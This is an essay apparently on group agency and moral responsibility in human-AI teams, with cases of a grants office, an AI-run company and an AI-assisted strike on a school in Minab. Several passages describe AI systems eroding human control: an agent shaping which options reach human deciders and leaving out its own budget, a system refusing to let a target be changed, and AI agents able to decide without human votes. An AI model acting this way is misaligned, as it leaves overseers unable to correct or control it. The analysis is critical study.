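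Pettit's work on commitment suggests looking at whether a team keeps its promises. Someone who announces an intention and then doesn't act on it can say she misjudged her own mind, or that she has since changed it. A group can't use the first excuse, because its attitudes are whatever its authorized voice declares them to be. It can also give up the second excuse in advance by making a pledge, if it has enough to gain from being known to keep its word. Suppose the funding team promises small firms 40 grants a year for three years, and firms hire staff in reliance on that promise. If the team answered complaints, explained any shortfall, and kept to 40 even after both members had come to prefer 20, that would be better evidence of agency than any of the four changes.

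### Who can rewrite the target

Since the total follows the target, anyone who can set the target at will controls the total. The researchers changed which firms the official favoured, but not her powers. If she can open the file and change the target to 60, the team will award 60 grants to small firms, so a human controls the total. The system's compensation then implements her choice, even when it corrects her own awards. Pettit calls this arm's-length control, in which someone lets routines run but stands ready to intervene.

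But she must have this power in practice. If she doesn't know that the file exists, or the system changes her figure back to 40 overnight, her right to edit it gives her no control. The researchers could test this by paying her to aim for 60 and seeing whether she gets it.

The target might instead be in a part of the system that only its developer can change. The developer then has the final say, so the control is still human even though neither member of the team has it. If the target can change only when both the official and the system agree, the case for control by the pair is much stronger.

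There may also be no file, and each member might look at previous years' totals, take 40 to be normal, and correct any departure from it. To change the target, researchers would have to show both members a false history in which small firms usually received 60 grants. If the members then worked towards 60, the target would lie in their shared idea of normal practice, which neither could change alone. That resembles group control, but it could also be a habit that nobody can reconsider. It would make sense to call 40 the pair's goal only if the pair had some way to revise the figure for good reasons, such as a collapse in the number of small firms.

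### When one member dominates a group agent

A group can be an agent even if one member controls it. The founder of a family firm might set the prices, choose the managers and overrule anyone who disagrees, but the firm still has accounts, contracts and plans, and it finds a new supplier when an old one fails. One could object that this is just a powerful person with obedient helpers, as Pettit concedes about groups with a single spokesperson. We could test this by looking at what happens when the founder dies. If the firm appoints a successor under its own rules, honours its contracts and continues to adapt its plans, it was already a group agent under the founder's control. If everyone leaves instead, the founder may have been the only agent.

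Struggles for power don't rule out group agency either. List says that a group can be an agent even if its members disagree deeply about its direction, as long as we still need to attribute goals to the group to explain what it does overall. Whether a group is an agent is therefore a separate question from who controls it. The official and the system could form one agent whether the official or the system dominates it.

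Domination by the system would be easy to miss. Suppose every change to the target needs the official's signature, but the system proposes all the changes and supplies all the evidence for them. She has signed every proposal so far. The records look the same whether she signed because the system determines what she thinks or because it has learned to propose only what she already wants. In the second case, she dominates the system without ever having to overrule it.

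Researchers could tell the two apart by having the system propose 60 one month and 20 the next, with an equally polished case for each. If she signed both, she would be following the system. Researchers could also give her a new policy to carry out and see whether the system's proposals changed to match. If she signed both proposals and the system also adapted to the new policy, each would have some influence over the other, and researchers would need to find out whose influence was stronger when she and the system disagreed.

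### Leaving, reconfiguring and replacing

One member may have power over the other without having power over the target. If the official resigns and nobody replaces her, the grants stop, so she can decide whether the team exists. But if her employer finds a successor within a week and the total stays at 40, her threat to resign won't give her much influence over how many grants go to small firms.

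She may also be unable to leave. Pettit requires human members to play their parts knowingly, but they don't have to do so voluntarily. A worker whose only alternative is starvation can still be a member of a company. So the official could be part of a group agent that she would like to leave. The AI system usually can't leave, but on this account that wouldn't by itself disqualify it from membership.

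The power to reconfigure the system matters more. If the official can turn off the system's compensation, it will give 18 grants to small firms regardless of what she does. She can then choose any total from 18 to 68 by deciding how many of her own 50 grants go to small firms, without changing the target.

Replacing the system might not change the total, which will still be 40 if the new system reads the same file and corrects her in the same way. The power to replace a partner gives her control over the total only if she can choose a partner that will work towards a different total. For the same reason, an employer's power to replace either member doesn't show that the employer controls the total, unless it could and would choose replacements for their views about small firms.

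### Guiding a result together

A simpler explanation of the team's resistance to change may be that the official and the system jointly keep the total on course, with no further agent involved. Mattei (2025) develops such an account in *Joint Guidance*. Alice and Bob are about to abseil down a cliff with their harnesses linked, and have agreed to lean back on the count of three. At "three", both faint from fright. They slump into the right position, the harness engages, and they descend in unison, just as planned.

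Their shared intention caused the descent by making them nervous, but they did not control it, either individually or as a group. The funding team could reach its target by a similar accident. Suppose that anxiety about missing the target makes the official ill, and her replacement, who has never heard of the target, happens to make exactly the right awards. Control therefore requires both that a goal cause the result it aims at and that someone or something be able to keep the result on course.

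According to Mattei, people act jointly only if they use a capacity for joint guidance. This capacity belongs to individuals and consists of representing the task as one that involves the other person and having a sense of being committed to doing it together. Mattei argues that controlling one's own part is not enough, because partners also have to adjust to each other. This is one reply to a possible objection that the climbers simply lost control of their own bodies, so joint guidance isn't needed to explain what went wrong. The reply seems right, because two climbers could each handle a rope perfectly and still fall if they ignored each other.

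Mattei considers it an advantage that this account needs no group subject. The account would explain why changing either member of the funding team leaves the total at 40, provided that each tracks the other's awards and remains committed to the target. But it is unclear whether the AI system qualifies, because Mattei describes guidance as a capacity of organisms and draws on research into psychological functions such as monitoring, updating and inhibition. An AI system can monitor a total and update its plans, and it might have a functional substitute for a sense of commitment, but whether that is enough is open to dispute.

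The two explanations differ most clearly when both members are replaced. A new official and a new system could also guide the total together, but we would still have to explain why they guide it to 40 rather than to the 25 that their own leanings would produce. If the team's file and procedures lead newcomers to aim for 40, then the target belongs to something that outlasts any particular pair, even if, as individualists say, it lasts only because newcomers agree to follow it.

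### What the members still control

If the team's target controls the total, it may seem that the members don't control anything. Szigeti says that people who believe in group control need it to leave individuals in control of their own actions and still be strong enough to make the group responsible as a group. Szigeti argues that doing both is hard if group control is causal.

List and Pettit reply that a group acts only through members who intentionally carry out the group's decisions. The official can refuse to carry out a decision, even if someone else then carries it out instead. Suppose a bakery applies for one of her 50 grants. It gets the money if she approves the application and not otherwise, so her approval makes the difference to whether the bakery gets a grant. The team's target makes the difference to how many small firms get one. The exclusion principle applies only to causes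 of the same effect, so her control over the bakery's grant does not compete with the target's control over the total.

She has still lost control over how many grants go to small firms. If she refuses every small firm on principle, the system will award 40 grants to small firms by itself, leaving the total unchanged. So members can keep control over their own actions when the group has control, but they can lose individual control over the overall result. They may regain it by acting together to change the group's procedures, which is why Pettit can say that they remain ultimately in charge.

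However, Pettit was writing about groups of humans. If the official and the system must both agree to change the target, the members together are still in charge, but the human members are not. The official would need the system's consent to regain the control she had given up, and a system committed to 40 might refuse.

She might also get round the procedure. Moen (2023), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, argues that members control a group's attitudes through strategic behaviour. For example, an official who has the final say on applicants' competence can block a project she thinks is useless by reporting that the applicant is incompetent. Similarly, the human member of the funding team could record ten medium-sized firms as small. The system would then count 40 small firms with grants when there were really only 30.

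This shows that a group's procedure may give members more control than it appears to, especially if they understand it well. But strategic behaviour doesn't always succeed, because other members can respond to it. If the system checked the firms' tax records, it could bring the total back to 40. The official would still control her own 50 awards, but she would need another trick, or the system's agreement, to control the total.

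## Who is responsible if the team is the agent

Suppose a care home applies to the grants office for money to replace dangerous wiring, and attaches a fire inspector's warning. The office's guidelines put urgent safety work first. But the project is large and has no local partner, so the system ranks it 212th and the official never opens it. That winter, a fire injures eleven residents. The official didn't know about the application, the system's developer could not have foreseen the office's preference for small projects, and it would be odd to resent the system. If the official and the system form a single agent, that agent may be the one to blame.

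### The responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* arises when it seems that someone should answer for a harm, but no individual seems sufficiently to blame. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) credits the idea to a 2004 article by Matthias about machines that learn. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2019) explains the gap with two conditions that go back to Aristotle: people are responsible for an action only if they control it and know what they are doing. Someone who hands a decision to a learning system gives up some control and knowledge, and what such a system does often surprises even its programmers. Adding more people may not help, because all of them together can still lack the necessary knowledge and control.

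Köhler says that those who think AI systems can't be responsible face the challenge of finding a relation that connects the systems' actions to agents who can be. Nyholm's answer is supervision, but the official wasn't supervising anything below fortieth place. She bears some blame because she chose to stop reading. Telakivi and colleagues suggest that when an AI device undermines someone's judgment, how we should assess that person depends on whether they chose to use the device and knew the risks. The official knew that she was leaving applications unread, but not that the system had stopped putting safety first. Her share of the blame seems small for a fire that injured eleven people.

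Gaps like this can occur without AI. Storrs-Fox discusses the scandal in which Britain's National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk of infection. Many doctors, managers and politicians made mistakes, but each contributed only a little, worked under pressure, or understood only part of the situation. Storrs-Fox thinks only the British state was fully culpable. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2024) similarly argues that the problem comes from how we think about responsibility, not from advanced technology.

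Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, whose work Tibebu and Shemtaga summarize, distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The official could explain to the residents what happened, answer questions from a public inquiry, and make sure someone reads every safety application in future. This would close the last three gaps without settling who deserves blame.

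### What makes a group blameworthy

List and Pettit set three conditions for holding an agent responsible, which Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, quotes from their 2011 book:

1. The agent faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
2. It has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge the options.
3. It has the control it needs to choose between them.

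The choice about the wiring clearly mattered morally, and the inspector's warning was in the office's files. Whether the pair had the necessary control depends on tests like those for the target of 40 grants. The remaining condition is moral understanding. List and Pettit think a group can judge moral questions because its members can judge them and put them on the group's agenda, but nothing put the care home on the grants office's agenda.

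Collins objects that a sophisticated machine could meet all three conditions. If a company's procedures and behaviour are enough to show that it understands what it is doing, a machine's can be too. Yet Collins thinks no current machine deserves blame, because blame is partly meant to make its target feel remorse, and machines feel nothing. Collins therefore adds a fourth condition, *moral self-awareness*, the capacity to feel that one has done wrong.

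A group can meet this condition through its members. In a parallel case, a lecturer who privately doesn't care about university rankings may still feel humiliated, as a member of staff, when her university drops in them. Collins attributes this humiliation to the university, because the lecturer feels it as part of her role and from the university's point of view. The grants official might likewise feel that "we" have wronged the residents, even if she doesn't think that she has. One human in the right role would be enough for the pair to meet the condition.

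The fourth condition is unnecessary if blame can serve its purpose without remorse. List tentatively defends the view that AI systems, like companies, might themselves be responsible under certain conditions. On that view, a group might be blameworthy even if it had no human members.

### Humans in the right places

Storrs-Fox agrees that present AI systems don't understand morality, and thinks that a mixed group gets its moral understanding from its human members. But an agent is culpable for a particular act only if it could have applied its moral understanding to that act, and a mixed group can do this only if humans play an appropriate role in bringing the act about.

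If the care home had ranked thirtieth, the official would have read the warning, and the office could have been culpable for rejecting the application. Because it ranked 212th, the office's culpability is less clear. The official never looked at the application, but she could have, and Storrs-Fox's condition concerns what the group was able to do. If the system had deleted every application ranked below hundredth before she logged in, the pair could not have applied her moral understanding to the care home. Storrs-Fox doesn't specify exactly which roles humans must fill, or therefore how easy it must be for them to step in.

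Under this condition, a company could avoid blame by removing people from every position in which they might notice a wrong, which seems to reward bad behaviour. But the company is culpable for the removal if humans took part in that decision and could see where it would lead, much as a drunk driver is culpable for having started to drink.

Storrs-Fox doubts that the humans in a mixed group can be blamed as a smaller group of their own, and compares them to the left-handed employees of a company. Those employees are probably not a group agent, because they have no goals of their own and coordinate only as part of the whole company. They still wouldn't become one if AI systems took over every right-handed employee's job. The mixed group may therefore be the only group agent to blame.

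This argument works when the humans coordinate only through the mixed group, but not if they also have a board that meets without the AI systems, sets policy and can switch those systems off. Such a board could be a group agent, and we could blame it for how it ran the company. The grants office has only one human, so there is no human group, and blaming "the humans" means blaming her.

Storrs-Fox concludes that AI agents should, as far as possible, act only as members of mixed groups, so that there is something to hold responsible for what they do. But Miller argues that robots that are not moral agents face a barrier to holding institutional roles, because the duties that come with a role usually depend on moral duties. If Miller is right, the grants system is part of the office's equipment and can't be a member of it. The office could still be culpable, but as a human organisation that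 used a machine badly.

### The case against hybrid responsibility

Hakli and Mäkelä argue that robots couldn't be morally responsible even if they had every ability that moral agency requires. They rely on Alfred Mele's view that autonomy depends partly on an agent's history. Two people may have the same values today, but if one developed them over a lifetime and the other received them overnight from brainwashers, only the first is autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä think that being engineered deprives a robot of autonomy in a similar way.

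The office's preference for small projects is an awkward case for this argument because no engineer put it there. It developed from eight months of notes and rankings. But engineers designed how the system learns from notes, and the system may be unable to evaluate whether the preference is a good one.

Hakli and Mäkelä also argue that people and robots can't form hybrid agents that are fit to be held responsible. They consider three kinds of argument for sharing responsibility between humans and machines to be invalid.

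- *Gradual properties*: Agency comes in degrees, so a machine with some agency must have some responsibility. But responsibility may begin only at a threshold, just as water at 50°C is not half boiling. Telakivi and colleagues, who include Hakli and Mäkelä, say that philosophers generally accept such a threshold.
- *Responsibility gaps*: Someone must be responsible, and no human is fully responsible, so the machine must make up the difference. But perhaps nobody is responsible for the rest.
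- *Extended agency*: A person and a machine can form one larger agent, so the machine carries part of that agent's responsibility. *Socializing Responsibility* (2018) defends the first step, arguing that several individuals or an institution can make up an extended agent that may be responsible. The second step doesn't follow. A jury can convict a defendant, but no juror delivers a twelfth of a conviction.

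Storrs-Fox can accept all of these criticisms. Calling a mixed group culpable doesn't imply that its AI members are, and Storrs-Fox first asks whether the group meets the conditions for blame instead of blaming it just to fill a gap in responsibility. The deeper disagreement is about whether any group can be morally responsible. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä write that, on the standard view, collectives of humans are not morally responsible agents, and neither are animals or robots. Storrs-Fox starts from the view that states and companies can be. Someone who would not blame the British state for the infected blood scandal has no reason to blame a mixed group either.

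### The Accountability Horizon

In April 2026, Tibebu and Shemtaga published a theorem about when it is possible to divide responsibility among the individual members of a human-AI group. For each type of outcome, every human and AI member gets a share, which may be zero. The division must satisfy four axioms:

- *Attributability*: a member gets a share only if its action affects the chance of the outcome.
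- *Foreseeability bound*: a member's share can't exceed the probability of the outcome given what the member did and knew.
- *Non-vacuity*: at least one member's share reaches some fixed minimum.
- *Completeness*: the shares add up to one.

The theorem applies only to groups with a feedback loop that runs through at least one human and one AI system. The grants office has such a loop, from the official's notes to the system's scores and back. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that such a loop produces some outcomes that only its members affect. By the first axiom, nobody outside the loop can then have a share of responsibility for those outcomes.

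Tibebu and Shemtaga use two measures of an AI system's autonomy. *Executive autonomy* is the proportion of its actions that its human supervisor would not approve. *Epistemic autonomy* is the proportion of the uncertainty about its beliefs that would remain if one knew the supervisor's beliefs. If the grants system scores 0.9 on the first and 0.8 on the second, the product, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, is meant to measure how much of the system's behaviour is its own and hidden from others. They conclude that no member of the loop can then foresee the loop's outcome with a probability above 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

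| | Largest possible share |
|---|---|
| Official | 0.28 |
| System | 0.28 |
| Total | 0.56 |

Completeness requires a total of 1, so at least 0.44 of the responsibility goes unassigned.

In a loop of *n* members, let *a* be the lowest such product among the AI systems. Each member can take at most 1 − *a*, so together they can take at most *n*(1 − *a*). This total reaches 1 only if *a* is no greater than 1 − 1/*n*, the threshold that Tibebu and Shemtaga call the Accountability Horizon. The threshold is 0.5 for two members, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. If a group has several loops, the smallest one that includes both humans and AI systems sets the threshold.

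In Tibebu and Shemtaga's hospital example, the smallest mixed loop has three members and the product is 0.175, so a full division is possible. In a trading firm with the same threshold, the product is 0.621, and a product of 0.700 would leave a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. In a third example, government officials review everything AI systems draft, and the systems don't adapt to the officials' responses within the same round of decisions, so there is no loop and the theorem doesn't apply, however autonomous the systems are. Tibebu and Shemtaga also checked the threshold on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they note that this tests whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real organisations.

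### Are the axioms right?

The foreseeability bound treats a probability as a maximum share of responsibility, but a person can be fully responsible for an unlikely outcome. Suppose someone loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger. The chance of killing the stranger is one in six, but if the stranger dies, the shooter is fully responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga appeal to the idea in tort law that liability should match the probability that the defendant caused the harm. We estimate that probability after the harm, when we are unsure who caused it. The bound uses the probability of harm before the act, which can be low even when we know who caused the harm.

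The cap of 0.28 also fails for outcomes that are likely anyway. If the office has given 90% of its grants to small projects for years, the official can predict with some confidence that it will do so again, even if she doesn't know how the system works. One of the bounds in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's ordinary probability, but the cap leaves it out.

The proof is also hard to apply to a loop of two, with one official and one AI system. Even if the system's beliefs are hidden from the official, they needn't be hidden from the system. According to the proof, an AI member can't predict the other members' autonomous responses, but here the only other member is human, and the two measures of autonomy apply only to AI systems. So it is unclear why the system's share should be at most 0.28. If the system could foresee the outcome with a probability of 0.72, the two shares could add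 up to one. But if an AI system can't bear any responsibility, as some think, the gap is larger, because the official's 0.28 leaves 0.72 unassigned.

Completeness is doubtful too. Nobody may be responsible if lightning burns down a barn, and two people who push a car off a cliff may each be fully responsible, for a total of two. Tibebu and Shemtaga support the axiom by citing joint and several liability, a legal rule that lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers. The rule helps ensure that someone pays, but it does so by ignoring the kind of cap that the foreseeability bound imposes. Tibebu and Shemtaga also consider requiring less than full allocation. If the office had to assign only half of the responsibility, the threshold for two members would rise to 0.75, and a product of 0.72 would fall below it.

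Strangely, the theorem would no longer rule out a full division of responsibility if more people joined the loop, even if nobody understood the system any better. If every note and every ranking had to pass through a different clerk, the loop would have four members, who could take up to 4 × 0.28 = 1.12 between them. An office could also close the gap by making the system more transparent. If the official could see enough of the system's reasoning to bring its epistemic autonomy down to 0.5, the product would be 0.45 and the limit on the total would rise to 1.10. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that transparency and audits can't close the gap at a fixed level of autonomy, but they count this change as reducing autonomy.

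The 0.9 for executive autonomy is also high, because it means that nine in ten of the system's actions are ones the official would rarely or never choose. The rankings have come to match her taste, so the true figure for the grants office is probably much lower. The office may well fall below the threshold, but the care home's application would still have gone unread.

### Who could take the remainder?

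The axioms give shares of responsibility only to individuals. If the pair could also receive a share, it might take the remaining 0.44. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions of members, and point out that the impossibility disappears if an axiom requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. So even if we accept the axioms for individual responsibility, the theorem does not rule out a responsible group agent.

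The theorem doesn't show that the team is an agent. Its conditions concern influence, autonomy and foresight, and a pair can meet them without having any goal of its own or any way of revising its plans. If the members' shares of responsibility don't account for the whole outcome, it doesn't follow that the team is responsible for the rest. Perhaps the shares were misjudged, or no one is responsible for the rest and those harmed have to bear the loss.

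A group also doesn't automatically foresee what its members can't. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that if the group's collective responsibility is capped by what the group can foresee, the impossibility still holds, but above a higher threshold. In the care home case, the files contained the warning and the official knew the safety rule, so the pair could have foreseen the danger if something had connected the warning to the rule.

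### How people divide blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes harms involving AI as typically arising from a mixture of human behaviour, system failures and poor oversight. People deciding whom to blame therefore usually have to choose among several causes.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. The versions varied whether Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether it made people ill. The researchers expected people to judge the human most harshly and the robot most leniently. But people's ratings of how wrong the action was depended most on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and the type of agent made no significant difference overall.

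In the grants office, two agents contributed to the harm. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) examined cases like this in driving, medicine and war, with 628 participants across three studies. Participants blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who followed one, and it made no difference whether the agent was a human or a machine. In the third study, blaming one agent reduced the blame for the other.

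People in that study seem to have treated blame as something to divide up, as in the completeness axiom, but this doesn't show that they were right to. The result is more useful as a warning that people might blame the official and her managers less if the grants office convinced them that its system was at fault, even if the managers had done nothing to deserve less blame. Blaming the pair as a whole might have the same effect, but testing that would take a separate experiment.

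### Responsibility across a network

Some sociologists reject the search for a single culprit. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, use "co-agency" for the way people and machines produce actions together. Their example is Noah, a boy whose careful handwashing during the COVID-19 pandemic grew into a compulsion. His therapists offer him a wristband that measures his heart rate and skin conductance and alerts him when his stress rises, so that he can resist the urge to wash. But his family might use the alerts to avoid stressful situations, which would reinforce his fears. The therapists understand little about how the device processes its data, and the engineers may not know what the family does with the alerts.

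Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility is spread across the whole network and that no single part can bear all of it. This is good advice for designing Noah's treatment, since everyone involved needs to know what the others are doing. It is less helpful after something has gone wrong, when a family wants to know who will answer for it. But Kropp and Renner also point out that certain actors authorize the introduction of an AI system, and that the system is never one of them. An inquiry into the fire could therefore start by finding out who brought the system into the grants office and what they expected the official to check.

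### Making the association liable

The care home's residents may want compensation more than a theory of blame, and Beckers and Teubner (2023) explain in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* why the residents might not get it. Under current law, they say, a victim gets nothing if the people involved did their duty and only the machine failed. There is also a gap in liability when people and algorithms work together so closely that nobody can tell which of them erred. In an example based on the Panama Papers, journalists use software to sort and select documents about tax evasion, and the resulting story accuses an innocent company. The law has no rule that makes the human-machine association itself liable.

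Beckers and Teubner propose three kinds of liability for three kinds of risk. When an algorithm works as someone's assistant, the person who delegated the task should be liable for what the algorithm does, as an employer is for an employee. When many algorithms interact, as in a stock-market flash crash, the industry should pay into a fund. When people and algorithms form a close association, it should be treated as a collective actor, and the members of the network behind it should bear the collective risk through a form of enterprise liability. In *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations?* they argue that models of individual accountability fail for such associations because the members' actions are no longer straightforwardly connected to the association's.

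Under a rule like this, the residents would have to show only that the association had wronged them, not whether the official or the system had made the mistake. Since legal status and agency are separate, the rule would work even if the pair were not an agent, and an individualist could support it as a convenient way of sharing costs among people.

### A shield for powerful members

Visala warns that if an AI system could be responsible for its own actions, its manufacturers, users and programmers might escape responsibility. Holding a group responsible carries a similar risk. The developer could say that the pair made the decision, and so could the director who left one official to deal with hundreds of applications. They would benefit most if the association had no money of its own, because the residents could win their case and still receive nothing. Beckers and Teubner's proposal avoids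 this problem to the extent that the members have to pay.

Blaming only individuals can also protect powerful people. *Liable, but Not in Control?* uses the term "quasi-automation" for decisions in which a human does little more than approve what a machine has decided, and examines self-driving cars, border searches and social media moderation. If the grants office made its official sign every ranking, she would be an obvious person to blame, even if she had no time to read most of the applications. Treating the pair as responsible would at least make it harder to put all the blame on her.

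Group blame doesn't have to replace individual blame. Storrs-Fox thinks that many individuals in the infected blood scandal deserve blame as well as the state. But since people may blame one party less when they blame another more, the law should not rely on public anger to reach everyone who deserves it. The association could compensate the residents first, then recover the money from those who could have changed how it worked. If the director had learned in March that nobody was reading past the fortieth application and decided against hiring a second official, the director's department should pay most of the bill.

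## The tests applied to a company, a military operation and a government

Few organisations are as simple as a grants office with one official and one AI system. Companies, armed forces and governments can have thousands of members, and outsiders rarely get to change one part and watch what happens. We can still ask the same four questions about them:

- Do the members share an intention?
- Does the group hold judgments that persist, and does it correct them when they conflict?
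- Are the parts integrated, so that what one part knows reaches the others that need it?
- What changes the outcome when someone alters it?

### A company run mostly by AI agents

A hypothetical company sells spare parts for lifts and has sixty employees. Over three years, AI agents take over purchasing, bookkeeping, customer service and most of the engineering, until only four people remain.

The company is the easiest case for group agency because it was probably a group agent before it started using AI agents. It had its own plan and could adapt it when circumstances changed. It is therefore enough to show that an existing agent survived a change of staff, as companies often do, rather than that people and machines can create a new agent together.

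The AI agents may not share an intention with anyone, but that matters little. The company pursued its plan even though many of its sixty employees cared about their wages rather than lifts.

The questions about judgments and integration are more demanding. Suppose the sales agent promises a hospital a part within two days, but the warehouse agent's records show that delivery takes nine. If the company finds the conflict, warns the hospital and changes what the sales agent may promise, it is correcting itself. AI agents might do this faster than the old staff did. But if one agent's target is more orders and the other's is less stock, both may meet their targets while the contradiction remains. A company that usually worked like this would be closer to a collection of separate programs than to a group agent.

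Changing the members exposes a weakness that the company didn't have when sixty people ran it. A new purchasing manager made little difference to the company's plan then, but if all the agents run on one model, the model's developer can change every department overnight. If the company stops accepting small orders after an update, although nobody has revised the plan, then the model, not the plan, was controlling which orders it accepted. Using models from several developers would make the company less vulnerable to any one developer's update.

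Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, offer a way to measure what happens as human members become fewer. They look at decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to settle a choice. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any member. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. If a committee of five runs the lift company by majority vote, any three members form a minimal coalition, and there are ten possible trios:

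| Humans on committee | AI agents on committee | All-human trios | Mixed trios | All-AI trios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

When an AI agent takes the third seat, the AI agents can make decisions without any human votes, and the humans need at least one AI vote to decide anything. The company may still be a group agent in every row, since it keeps the same procedures, contracts and plan. People can therefore lose control of a group agent while it continues to exist.

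Counting votes can also miss a loss of control. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways for humans to lose influence: fewer of them take part in decisions, AI systems gain decision-making power, or AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide. They call the last of these agenda control. For example, if the purchasing agent drafts the list of possible savings and leaves out its own budget, a committee of five humans choosing from that list won't cut that budget.

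Having fewer humans could also make the company less of a group agent. The founder had to consider employees' views because they could refuse an order, resign or talk to a newspaper. If the founder replaces them all with AI agents that do exactly what the founder wants, the company may become one person with a very capable tool. As with the family firm, the test is whether the company continues its plan after the founder dies.

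With no human members, the company could still meet List's functional definition of an agent, but it would lack the human moral understanding that Storrs-Fox thinks a mixed group needs to be culpable. The lift company is probably a group agent as long as its plan outlasts changes to its staff, founder and models. Evidence that the plan had been rewritten because of a single update or death would count against this.

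### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, has identified 157 people who died, 123 of them children. The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System to help choose targets. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, explains that Maven analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, and that it supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

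Press reports trace the error to an outdated record. The school building was originally part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. According to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note went unseen because the military's computer systems were not connected. According to Bloomberg's sources, as summarized in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and Maven recommended it as a target. The sources also say that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the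 site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* relays a different account from CNN's sources, who say that staff ignored the targeting platform's alerts to re-verify old intelligence in order to save time. Both accounts could be true, since staff might have missed the analyst's note and also dismissed a general warning about old data. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. It adds that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones.

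Officials have said much less. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the US was still investigating and never targets civilians. Central Command would not comment on whether AI had a role. By June, according to Airwars, the US had not officially admitted harming civilians but had said that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on a Revolutionary Guards base. Egypt Independent reports that, according to members of Congress, the general who reviewed the case submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command has held it since. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to delay publication until after the November elections. The findings were still secret on 26 November, after the elections, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was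 betrayed by AI* (2026).

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike ("Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...", The Next Web, June 2026).

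### What a human final decision leaves open

The retired general David Petraeus also believes that a human made the final decision to strike the school, though EconoTimes notes that this is his personal assessment. He is probably right, but a person can make the final decision and still have little influence over the result.

O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One person approving them all without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. Many people presumably shared the work, so the actual time per target may have been much longer. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that military operators have very little time to review the intelligence on a target. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports similar concerns at a hearing in Washington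 in September.

What the approvers would have done in other circumstances matters more than whether they approved this strike. If they regularly rejected recommendations for good reasons, they had real control over which sites the US attacked. If they approved nearly everything, control lay mostly with whoever or whatever recommended the sites. If careful people with plenty of time would also have approved the school because the record called it a military facility, then preventing the strike required correcting the record rather than adding another approver. The published accounts fit this last possibility best, although the ignored alerts suggest that more careful staff might also have prevented the strike.

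The commanders and their staff probably shared an intention to carry out the campaign. There is no public evidence that Maven had an intention about what it and the staff would do together. Semafor describes a program in which personnel plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping, which sounds more like a tool than a participant.

The military's records also listed the school as a military site for years, even though at least one analyst had noticed the change. This looks like a group judgment that survives disagreement among members. But a group agent also has to notice conflicts between its judgments, and the analyst's note and the record were apparently in separate systems. The military's parts were not integrated well enough for anyone to resolve the contradiction.

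One failure doesn't show that an organisation can't correct itself. In 1988, long before Maven, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. The military's response to Minab will be better evidence. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one "checks the answer afterwards". Hudson points out that no rule requires the Pentagon, after grave civilian harm, to pause, commission an independent audit or account publicly for what happened. The Pentagon did give the case to a general outside Central Command, so it has made some attempt at correction.

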